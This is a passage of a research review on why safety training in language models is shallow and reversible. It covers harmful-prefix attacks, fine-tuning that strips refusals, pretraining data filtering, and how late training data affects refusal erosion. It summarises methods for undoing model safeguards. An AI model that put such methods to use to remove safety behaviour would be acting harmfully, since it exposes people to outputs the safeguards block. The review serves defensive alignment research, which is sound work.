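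Training a model to switch to a refusal after a harmful start makes it less likely to continue the harmful answer. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 256 safety examples, half of them with an answer that started harmfully and then turned into a refusal, along with ordinary requests to preserve its other behaviour. When the answer already began with 40 tokens of harmful text, the rate of harmful answers fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from preference training in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, this training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO.

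After shallow training, a model can still detect harm later in its answer, but the training hasn't connected that detection to stopping. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal activity differs more clearly between harmful and harmless answers as the answer goes on, though the difference is easiest to read when researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn.

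### Reverting under further training

Shallow safety training is also easy to undo. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on harmful examples, six updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Fine-tuning changed the predictions for the first few tokens most, because the chat model's loss on harmful answers was highest there. A version of fine-tuning that kept those early predictions close to the original model's held the rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use this protection, but someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune without it.

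Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a more general reason for reversion, which is that pretraining uses far more data than alignment. They model training as compressing several datasets at once and derive that a small amount of new training raises the loss on each older dataset in inverse proportion to its size:

$$|D_{\text{pre}}| \, \Delta_{\text{pre}} \;\approx\; |D_{\text{align}}| \, \Delta_{\text{align}}$$

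Here $|D|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta$ is the rise in loss on it. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the weaker one stretches further.

To test the idea, the researchers saved checkpoints during SFT and trained each one on answers written by an earlier or a later checkpoint. Training on an earlier checkpoint's answers always gave a lower loss than training on a later one's, though sometimes only just (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). This might be partly because earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable answers.

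In the other test, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. Scores fell steeply at first and then more slowly. The drop was steeper in larger models (up to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (up to 3 trillion tokens).

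These results show that fine-tuning is easy to reverse, and that more fine-tuning doesn't necessarily make its effects last longer. They are weaker evidence that models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour in particular, because the second round of training pushed the models towards unsafe answers or negative reviews, not towards the mixture found in ordinary text. The theory also treats all the data as one pool, so it can't show whether the order of training matters.

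### Knowledge that the model never learned

If the behaviour that returns comes from pretraining, developers can try to change what the model learns at that stage. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter used a keyword list and removed 8–9% of the documents. A more selective version passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which took less than 1% of the training compute.

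They measured knowledge with harmless questions on related topics. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that didn't show the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no measurable loss of general abilities.

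The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. By contrast, the unlearned models of Sheshadri and colleagues recovered most of their score on questions from the same benchmark after training on two examples. The models and tests differ, but the gap is large enough to be good evidence of a difference between suppressing knowledge and never having learned it.

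The protection has limits. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms, and it is only about 0.05% of the models' earlier training data. The filtered models could also easily use a passage containing the answer when it was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Adding documents with false biology to the training data didn't help, and fine-tuning on them often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps by teaching them to guess better.

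Filtering pretraining data also seems to remove knowledge but not dispositions. Other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can become rude or compliant without learning any particular fact. A model may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid, which would fit the mixed results of pretraining on stories about misaligned AI.

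### What the model read last

For a disposition such as refusing, the end of pretraining may matter more than its overall content. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been pretrained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens, using a different kind of data for each. They then gave all six the same SFT, which included examples of refusal, and the same DPO, which used preferences for helpful answers.

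After SFT, the copies were within about one point of each other on refusal, following instructions and general ability. DPO then reduced refusals of harmful requests by 32.2 points in the copy last trained on ordinary web text before SFT, and by 24.0 points in the copy last trained on text about safety. The DPO data weren't meant to change refusals, so neither drop measures the effect of an attack.

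The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. To test whether other specialised text would have the same effect, Lu and colleagues gave the other copies more carefully filtered web text, mathematics, synthetic educational material, or discussion of norms and how AI should behave. Only the safety text protected refusals consistently on all three tests, though the educational material helped on some. The text about norms contained more refusal phrases than the safety text, so memorising such phrases can't alone explain the safety text's effect.

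Two further copies received the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders, to test the effect of order. The table shows how many points of refusal each copy lost under DPO.

| Last text before SFT | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 |
| Safety | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 |
| Filtered web, then safety | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety, then filtered web | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

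The protection disappeared when the safety text came first. A theory based only on the amount of data, such as the one Ji and colleagues propose, would predict the same loss of protection in either order.

The effect appeared under GRPO as well as DPO. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to teach two of the copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy. A Pythia model of the same size showed the same pattern under DPO, although its copies weren't as well matched after SFT.

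The protection faded as the extra text became a smaller share of the model's training data. After 49 billion tokens of training, 500 million tokens of the extra text made up about 1% of the total and preserved 9.1 points of refusal (on a slightly different set of prompts from the main result). After 504 billion tokens, the same amount preserved 3.0 points, which is within the variation between runs, and after 4 trillion it preserved about 0.5. Later checkpoints might just be harder to change, so the researchers also tested smaller amounts on the 49-billion-token model. The effect was still clear with 50 million tokens but had almost vanished with 5 million, so the share seems to matter.

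If that holds at larger scales, matching the 1% share for a model like K2-Horizon would take about 150 billion tokens of safety text. Lu and colleagues had 219 million, which they repeated to fill the window. Modern midtraining stages are large enough to hold 150 billion tokens of safety text, but developers would have to find or generate it.

The safety copy did not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones either. It also refused more harmless requests than the web copy and scored about 0.9 points lower on general ability. A separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were.
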